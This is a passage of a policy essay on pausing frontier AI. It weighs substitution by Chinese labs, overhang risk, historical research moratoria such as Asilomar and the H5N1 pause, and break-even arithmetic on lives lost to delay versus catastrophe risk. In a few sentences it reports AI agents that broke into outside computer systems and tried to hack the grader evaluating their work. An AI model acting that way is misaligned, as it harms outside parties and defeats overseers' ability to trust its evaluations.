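American opponents of a pause worry most that work in other countries would take the place of American work. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to close it.

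Chinese companies would need a year to close a lead of four to eight months, which means progressing at one-third to two-thirds of their earlier pace. They would slow down because they learn from American companies. They adopt algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Americans stopped producing better models, there would be nothing better to distil. A pause by the leader would therefore slow its followers too, which did not happen with battery recycling. The effect would end once they caught up, and nobody has tested how well Chinese companies would do without American models to learn from.

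These estimates also give a rough idea of the lag of open-weight models, because the best of them are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the field in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Chip controls could lengthen the year. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to have a licence for such chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent these chips at all. Smuggling and China's own chip industry limit the rule's effect,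 and every restriction gives that industry more reason to grow.

AI development could also move to countries other than China. Scher and colleagues expect that even a joint pause by the United States and China would last only a couple of years before another country caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely, and that illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad. If she is right about who would leave, the work that moved would be more dangerous than the work that stopped.

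### The overhang argument

Belrose also argued, as many others have since repeated, that a pause could be dangerous even if everyone obeyed it. Chips would keep getting better while nobody trained larger models, and when the pause ended, companies could use all the improvement at once. People call this unused potential an overhang. The resulting jump in ability would leave little time to notice problems in one generation of models before building the next. Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals comes from such jumps.

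The size of the overhang depends heavily on what continues during the pause. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. Most current proposals are for much shorter pauses. For a three-year pause, the possible increases in effective training computation at equal cost are as follows.

| Assumption | From better chips | From better algorithms | Combined |
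|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose's rate for chips, and no algorithmic research | 2.3 times | None | 2.3 times |
| The same, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 2.3 times | 27 times | 62 times |
| A critic's figures | 64 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The critic's figures come from a reader's comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay that disputes Belrose's conclusion. The reader multiplies by a further eight for growing budgets, for a total of over 32,000. That is too high, because it assumes a new generation of chips every year, each four times as good as the last, but the graphics cards in the example come out about every two years. The middle row is more realistic for a pause that stops only the largest training runs. Most of its overhang comes from algorithms, so extending the pause to research would shrink the jump and close a loophole.

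An overhang can cancel the delay from a pause. Suppose companies release a more capable generation every six months, and the sixth from now, due in three years, will be dangerous. If they pause for two years and then resume at the old pace, the dangerous generation arrives in five years. If they instead catch up completely within six months of restarting, it arrives in three years, as it would have without the pause. In that case, safety researchers will have had two extra years with today's models, but only six months, rather than two and a half years, with the next five generations.

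Whether that is a bad exchange depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models. Belrose argued that safety researchers achieved little before 2020 because they had no capable models to study, and that a pause would put them back in that position. The argument was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. They now have agents that have broken into outside computer systems, and could probably spend two years usefully studying why those agents did so.

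### Replies to the overhang argument

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if companies can then catch up quickly. It argues that they probably couldn't catch up completely, because a company learns to do huge training runs partly by doing slightly smaller ones. To avoid a jump, it suggests a ceiling on training that rises gradually instead of disappearing on a set date.

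*Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would reduce investment in everything AI companies depend on, including chip factories, research and the training of new specialists. These would take time to recover, and some could only be rebuilt one after another. Several readers replied that companies would still buy chips to run existing models. This objection is even stronger in 2026, when far more people use AI.

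Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted engineers to other work, but it also produced the jet engine. When drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it did not quite reach the earlier trend.

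Heninger concludes that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or slower. The many graphs he searched are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because few of those technologies had stopped for outside reasons and then restarted freely. He also argues that bans deter investors and students, and that governments rarely lift them completely. Both effects should be weak for a pause of a few months with a known end date, since investors could wait. But such a short pause would also build up little overhang.

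Longer pauses are riskier in this respect. The AI Futures Project worries that chips would accumulate under an agreement and cause a very fast jump in AI capabilities if the agreement collapsed. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people who foresee such a jump may never dare to end the pause.

### Which substitutes would be safer

Selling access to existing models is probably the safest large-scale use for the chips. Companies already know a good deal about how these models fail, can monitor them, and would keep earning money. The AI Futures Project suggests that a pause could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Nobody could then train a new frontier model, though companies might prepare training data for when the pause ended, and engineers would still find ways to run models more cheaply.

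Under the same proposal, a slowdown that allows some training would reserve about 70 percent of computing power for customers, 25 percent for safety research and 5 percent for making models more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the 25 percent. Any company that used its safety share to gain an advantage would then give its competitors the same advantage. However, foreign laboratories could also read the results, and the requirement may lead researchers to avoid testing their best methods on secret frontier code.

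Running existing models is much less safe if a company uses them for its own AI research. A pause on training would then lead to faster work on algorithms, and could produce the largest overhang of all. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models at least nine months old to help with such research, a longer version of the waiting period Amodei proposed. Auditors would have to read enough of the models' activity to recognise AI research.

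Smaller single-purpose models, such as those that predict protein shapes, could provide some of the medical benefits that a pause would delay. Barnett would permit training in narrow, safe fields. Someone would have to decide which fields are safe, because a model that designs useful proteins might also help design harmful ones.

A pause that covered only the best-known American companies would push customers and researchers towards downloadable models, which are harder to control than models that a company runs itself. It would also push them towards the worst replacements, which are hidden training runs and laboratories in countries with looser rules.

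## What moratoria on laboratory research did to science and safety

Scientists and governments have sometimes stopped experiments because they feared what the experiments might create. A pause on AI training is more like these cases than like a ban on an insecticide, because it would also stop research before anyone had a product to sell. Molecular biologists put off some genetic experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers stopped work on a deadly bird flu in 2012. The US government withheld money from embryonic stem cell research in 2001 and from some virus research in 2014 and 2025. The safety pauses led to workable rules fairly quickly but produced very little evidence about how large the danger was.

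### The 1974 letter

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students was also interested in copying the virus's genes inside the bacterium *E. coli*. In June the microbiologist Robert Pollack called to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg consulted other scientists and put off the experiment. By 1973 new methods had made it much easier to cut and join DNA, and biologists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

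In July 1974 Berg, who chaired the resulting committee, and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before anyone joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and sought no limits on other work in molecular biology. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

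Many scientists disliked the letter's request for a moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that everyone complied. Both helped organise the meeting that followed, so they are not neutral witnesses. Their account is plausible, though, because a biologist who ignored the letter would have had to publish the results to get credit for them, which would have revealed the violation.

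### The Asilomar meeting

The moratorium lasted until a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. The 155 participants were 83 people from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. On the last day they debated a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands.

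Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they entered through air locks, changed their clothes and showered on the way out, and the laboratory filtered or burned its exhaust air. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants continued to defer a few experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

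The seven months of the moratorium had produced almost no data on whether the new organisms were dangerous. The organisers wrote that even the limited research then under way had shown how hard it was to evaluate the hazards. They chose to make the work safer without first settling how risky the experiments were, starting with strict precautions that they could relax if later evidence justified it.

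### How the rules loosened

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out that the NIH paid for most of the research and could stop funding anyone who broke the guidelines.

Experiments that the guidelines allowed then produced evidence about the risks. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent over a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* too weak to live in the human gut. In a high-security laboratory, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH did one of the experiments deferred under the 1974 letter. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and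 several times in the following years. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

The argument went on longer outside the laboratories. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, describes five years of hostile hearings, draft laws and lawsuits after Asilomar. In the summer of 1976, while Harvard was planning a new laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium. It appointed a review board of citizens, including clerical workers and physicians, which did not report until January 1977. The city then allowed the work under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's.

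### Whether the danger was ever real

Some biologists said in 1975 that the new organisms posed no risk. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer conceded that these critics had been right, since scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judged in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the fears had been "greatly overstated". James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

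On this evidence, the restrictions on joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA guarded against a danger that wasn't real. The experiments on antibiotic resistance are different, because giving a dangerous germ resistance to the drugs doctors use against it is plainly hazardous, and the NIH still requires special approval for it. The 1974 committee therefore identified at least one real danger along with several imaginary ones, and had no way to tell them apart at the time.

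The moratorium itself delayed little research, because it lasted seven months and covered only two types of experiment. The strict guidelines that followed probably delayed more. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory, one of the few with the required level of security. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. A rival team working with the company Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded that August, so diabetics did not have to wait for the Harvard team. Genentech's success is also an early example of researchers finding a substitute outside the rules.

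Before the moratorium, at an earlier Asilomar conference on the hazards of biological research in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He thought avoiding this might be worth even five or ten deaths. Nobody has shown that the moratorium delayed a cancer treatment. Berg and Singer write that useful products took longer than expected mainly because the science was harder than it had looked.

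Regulation may even have helped the biotechnology industry around Boston. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that companies settled there partly because local rules made clear what they could build and protected them from sudden public opposition. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had passed such rules. But companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

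### What the anniversary assessments concluded

Assessments published in 2025 agree more about the physical danger than about why Asilomar mattered. Imperiale and Casadevall call the guidelines a success because regulators could loosen them in some areas and tighten them in others. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks the meeting's legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves, rather than any particular rule. Scheffler's history of Boston complicates that idea, because city councils and residents kept making rules long after the scientists considered the matter closed. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, report that a European organisation of molecular biologists influenced the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

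An older complaint is that the participants ignored ethics and the possible uses of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer reply that the participants left these out deliberately, because they had only four days and the uses were still speculative. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, but it left the wider questions to people who had not been at the meeting.

A summit at Asilomar in February 2025 took up some of those questions and produced 27 appeals on the governance of biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Biologists now want to design microbes that live outdoors, such as bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). The 1975 rules were written for modified organisms that would stay in the laboratory, so they offer little help with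 microbes meant for use outdoors.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. They wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Critics feared that the viruses might escape or that someone might use the published results to make a weapon.

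On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and on all work with versions that already did. Surveillance and other influenza research continued.

The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending it until governments had agreed on safety conditions. The researchers ended it in January 2013, except in the United States and in US-funded laboratories elsewhere, which waited a few more weeks for new funding rules. Both teams published their papers in full during the pause, so it delayed further experiments but did not keep the first results secret.

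Governments used the year to write rules about who could do such work and in what kind of laboratory. They did not settle how likely an escape was, and the two sides still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth doing.

### The funding pauses of 2014 and 2025

The disagreement returned in 2014, after American government laboratories exposed staff to live anthrax, sent out a contaminated flu sample and found forgotten vials of smallpox. In October the government paused funding for "gain-of-function" research, defined for the pause as experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch through the air. It exempted tests on natural strains unless researchers expected the tests to have that effect.

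The pause at first stopped 21 projects, including some that its supporters had not meant to stop. For example, ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to infect mice to test drugs and vaccines. The NIH eventually let 10 of the 21 continue, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The government also commissioned a risk-benefit analysis of about 1,000 pages. The analysts could compare types of experiment, but found very little data on how often people make mistakes in such laboratories. The three-year pause was long enough to collect some, but it included no programme for doing so.

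In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a panel that reviewed the riskiest proposals before they were funded. The panel had examined only three projects by early 2023. Either very few projects were dangerous, or officials were sending the panel too few of the dangerous ones.

Which projects could continue depended on how the pause was defined. In 2016, for example, the NIH decided that a bat coronavirus project, partly carried out in Wuhan, fell outside it. The researchers had to stop and report if any hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, so the agency relied on them to say when they had passed that limit. In 2021 the NIH said that they had failed to report promptly when one hybrid made mice sicker, which the grant holder disputed. The agency also said that these viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid to have turned into it.

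A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to pause funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had done so. His order was not limited to three viruses, and it also ended funding for such work in China and Iran. By July the NIH had told scientists to suspend all or part of dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The 120-day deadline passed in September without a new policy.

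Nobody knows whether any of these pauses prevented an outbreak, because a pathogen was unlikely to escape from these laboratories in any single year even without a pause.

### Limits on stem cell funding

The best measurement of how much a restriction sets back research comes from a dispute about morality rather than safety. Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but scientists destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on cell lines that already existed and refused it for any created later. Scientists could still use private or state money for the newer lines. The policy in one sense relaxed the rules, since the government had never funded this research before, but scientists had expected more generous terms.

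Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting citations:

1. They took 16 of the papers that had founded the field and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separately for American and foreign authors.
2. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the stem cell policy did not affect RNA interference.
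3. They treated any fall in American stem cell research relative to foreign work, beyond what happened in RNA interference, as the effect of the policy and the uncertainty around it.

American output was 35 to 40 percent lower than expected over the whole period. The shortfall was about 59 percent in 2002–03 and 29 percent in 2004–07, though output in 2007 alone was not clearly different from what was expected.

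The timing raises doubt about whether Bush's policy caused the shortfall. He announced it in August 2001, and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication, yet American output was already 51 percent below expectations that year. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists had held back since the disputed presidential election of 2000 because nobody knew what the next government would allow. If so, uncertainty about a restriction did as much harm as the restriction itself. But the research for many of the papers published in 2001 must have begun before the election, so some of the gap may have had another cause.

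Rich universities recovered first. On average, output fell by about 33 percent at the top 25 American universities and by 46 percent elsewhere. The top 25 had almost fully recovered soon after 2003. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. Researchers who took private money had to keep it apart from their federal grants, often in a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because of this burden, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

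American scientists could also get round the limits by working with foreign partners. Britain, Israel and Singapore had looser rules and wanted to attract the research. Papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists dropped in 2001 but were unaffected afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further.

The method follows research that built on the original discoveries, so it can miss a completely new approach. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and an American team did the same with human cells. Yamanaka had wanted to avoid using embryos, so the moral objection to using them, though not necessarily Bush's policy, helped produce a substitute that many laboratories now prefer.

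### The pauses compared

| Pause | Who imposed it | What could continue | What people learned during it | Whether work moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists, voluntarily | Everything except two types of experiment | How to contain the organisms, but little about their danger | No known cases until the later guidelines |
| H5N1, 2012–13 | Influenza researchers, voluntarily | Surveillance and most other influenza research | Which safety conditions governments would accept | Little sign of it |
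| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014–17 | US government, through funding | Most tests on natural strains, and 10 of the 21 stopped projects | How experiments compare in risk, but not how often accidents happen | Nobody measured it |
| Stem cells, 2001–09 | US government, through funding | Work on older cell lines, and anything with private or state money | Nothing about safety, which was not the issue | Yes, to richer universities and foreign partners |

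The voluntary pauses held surprisingly well, perhaps because the leading researchers in a small field imposed them. Scientists worked around the stem cell limits most, and those were the limits whose purpose they rejected. This pattern is some evidence that a pause on frontier AI would hold better if AI researchers themselves wanted it, though four cases are too few to prove it.

The stem cell figures are also relevant to Häggström's assumption that AI companies would not store up advances during a 14-day wait between models. American stem cell output returned to roughly the expected level by 2007 but did not rise above it, so researchers did not make up for the papers they had not written earlier. This is mild evidence that work does not always rebound after a restriction. However, the funding limits were still in force in 2007, and a company that knows it will restart in two weeks can prepare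 much more easily than a scientist who has lost a grant.

### How the AI debate uses Asilomar

People have invoked Asilomar for one new technology after another, including gene editing and AI (*A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice Magazine). The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI there in 2017, and its 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause cited the conference's principles. In September 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). American public radio then returned to the Asilomar precedent in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain 2026), which asked whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example and presented the slowdown as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

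Competitive pressure was milder in 1974. Biologists competed for discoveries and prizes, but a laboratory that waited seven months did not risk bankruptcy. Berg and his colleagues could promise to stop particular experiments themselves. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* turned to the US government because they did not expect any company to stop alone.

Critics of the comparison also point out that a small number of university and public laboratories did most of the research, and that most of the American ones depended on a single funder, the NIH. Inf'OGM (2025), a French news site that follows genetically modified organisms, writes that private investors were absent or rare in 1975 but are now everywhere in biotechnology and digital technology. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but no government agency can put similar pressure on companies that raise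 billions of dollars from investors.

There was some commercial interest, though. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of joining DNA in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Imperiale and Casadevall note that private companies voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines. This is encouraging evidence that AI companies would follow safety rules that let them keep working, but much weaker evidence that they would obey a complete halt, because the biotechnology companies never faced one.

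The 1974 letter was also easier to obey because it listed experiments that any biologist could recognise. An instruction not to train a more capable model is much vaguer, because developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. In December, Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the US National Security Agency had made a narrower request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

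Containment is harder for AI companies to copy. Asilomar succeeded largely because biologists could continue almost all their research in sealed rooms with weakened bacteria, and learn there whether the danger was real. AI companies could similarly train and test new models on computers with no internet connection, from which OpenAI's agents could not have attacked outside systems. But the companies earn their money by letting millions of people use the models. Like the microbes designed to live in concrete, a commercial model has to leave the laboratory, and laboratory tests can reveal only some of what it will do after release.

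## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk from frontier AI

A pause on frontier AI could cause deaths by delaying medical advances, but it could also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. We can't estimate the size of either effect from past restrictions. We can, however, use simple arithmetic to work out how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to outweigh the deaths from delay.

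### A break-even rule for people alive today

A pause saves lives in expectation if

*R* × *N* > *T* × *a* × *D*

*R* is how much the pause lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and *N* is the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion. *T* is the length of the pause in years. *D* is the number of deaths each year from all causes, about 62 million, and *a* is the share of those deaths that AI would have averted without the pause. The left side is the expected number of lives saved, and the right side is the number lost to delay.

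If AI would have averted a tenth of all deaths, a one-year pause would result in 6.2 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the pause must lower the probability of catastrophe by 6.2 million divided by the world population of 8.2 billion, or roughly 0.08 percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would avert | Risk reduction needed for a one-year pause | For a 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|
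| 1% | 0.008 points | 0.23 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 2.3 points |
| All | 0.76 points | 23 points |

The 30-year figures are rougher because yearly deaths will rise as the world's population ages, and because some of the people who will die in that period have not been born yet.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the true risk is 5 percent, a one-year pause has to remove about 15 percent of that risk to break even in the extreme case where AI would have averted every death that year. If AI would have averted a tenth of those deaths, the pause has to remove only about 1.5 percent of the risk.

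If the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain halved a 5 percent risk of extinction, the risk would fall by 2.5 percentage points. That is more than the 1.5 points needed to justify a two-year pause, even in the extreme case where AI would have averted all deaths during the pause. But if the risk is only 0.5 percent, halving it would reduce it by 0.25 points, which is enough only if AI would have averted less than about a sixth of those deaths.

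### How many deaths AI would avert

Past forecasts, such as the assumption that India could have had Golden Rice by 2002, are a reason to distrust high values of *a*. AI may design a drug in a week, but the drug still needs clinical trials, factories and doctors to prescribe it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but even he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates. A tenth of all deaths is already more than the number of children under five who die each year.

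Even if adoption is slow, though, a pause could still lead to many deaths. Suppose the share of deaths that AI averts would rise steadily from zero to half over 20 years. A one-year pause delays that whole rise by a year. It leads to about 15 million additional deaths within ten years and about 30 million within 20. Slow adoption postpones most of this loss but doesn't remove it. The loss shrinks only if something other than the AI model, such as a shortage of patients for trials, would have held up the cure anyway.

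### How long a pause is worth its cost

Each extra year of a pause leads to about as many deaths as the one before, but it probably reduces the risk by less, because researchers solve the easier problems first. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and safety research during the pause removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year removes 1 percentage point, the tenth about 0.4 and the thirtieth about 0.05. On these assumptions, the pause should end after three years if AI would prevent every death, and after 25 years if it would prevent a tenth of deaths.

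Pauses also tend to last longer than planned. The 2012 pause on influenza research was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. If a two-year AI pause grew in the same proportion, it would last 12 years. In the case where AI would avert a tenth of deaths, the risk reduction needed to justify the delay would then rise from 0.15 to 0.9 percentage points, and the later years might not contribute much of it.

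### Counting years of life

The break-even rule counts every death equally, although a catastrophe would kill children too, while most people who die in an ordinary year are old. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI medicine gave each person it saved another ten years, someone who died because of delay would lose a quarter as many years of life as the average person killed in a catastrophe. The risk reduction needed to justify a one-year pause would then fall from 0.76 to 0.19 percentage points, even if AI would have prevented every death in the year of delay.

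Bostrom expects far more than ten years, because he assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. That raises the loss for people who die during a pause, but it raises the loss from a catastrophe by as much, because the victims would have lived that long too, so the requirement goes back to roughly 0.76 points. The prospect of very long lives is therefore a strong reason not to give up AI forever, but it doesn't make a short pause much harder to justify than a simple count of deaths does.

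### Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom, who became known for warning about extinction from AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, people either launch it immediately or never. They have an average of 40 years left to live without it, and 1,400 if they launch it and it doesn't kill everyone. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. If a successful launch adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent.

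Hardly anyone proposes a choice between now and never, and Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Expected years of life after a wait of *t* years are

(1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*)) × 1,400

where *m* is the yearly death rate before launch, *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months.

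That result depends heavily on *m*. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5 percent. About 0.76 percent of the world's people actually die each year, because most are young enough to have decades left. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short wait by about threefold. Putting the actual death rate into his formula gives much longer waits.

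| Initial risk | Yearly fall in remaining risk | Best wait at Bostrom's death rate | Best wait at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the correction supports waiting years rather than months.

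In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. He recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months. This advice assumes that a company can control a finished system while studying it. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers also tried to hack the grader evaluating their work, so a system can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

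Bostrom also compares pauses of a fixed length with pauses that end when safety tests give good enough results. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 percent. It shortened the average wait in some scenarios, and in others it lengthened the wait and lowered the risk at launch. The gains are small partly because he assumes infrequent tests that can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

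### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, and it rises as people get richer. At a 1 percent risk, people should stop when *v* reaches 10. At a 2 percent risk they should stop at 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should not start.

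How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, people should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If it loses value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up".

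His second model treats the risk as a single gamble that people take when they adopt AI. With the faster loss of value, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, and only up to 7.1 percent for infinite wealth. If AI also halves death rates, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medical benefits than on wealth, and *a* is again the benefit that matters most.

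Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, but he leaves this out of his model. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice under some of his assumptions.

Spending on safety research, like delay, can reduce risk. In his 2025 paper, Jones uses the US government's usual value of about $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Across many simulations, the best level of spending on AI safety averaged over 8 percent of national output a year, even when he gave no weight to future generations. The result depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody has measured. But it suggests that a pause with little money for safety research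 would waste much of the time it gained.

### Counting people not yet born

About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, extinction would prevent 13 billion births over the next century, in addition to killing 8.2 billion people. If AI would have averted every death during a one-year pause, counting both groups lowers the risk reduction needed to justify the pause from 0.76 to 0.29 percentage points. Over longer periods, future people make up almost all of those counted. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, if all possible future people count equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

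Jones's model can give the opposite result. When he puts more weight on the future and assumes that AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But he compares adopting AI with never having it. Later generations would still get the longer lives after a temporary pause, so his result is an argument against a permanent ban and has little relevance to a delay of a few years.

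### Pauses that raise the risk

The analysis so far assumes that *R* is positive, but a pause could also make a catastrophe more likely. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay exposes humanity for longer to other dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. If those dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a 30-year pause would add about 3 percentage points of risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly concludes that humanity should wait only while a year of safety work removes more risk than the other dangers add. He was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

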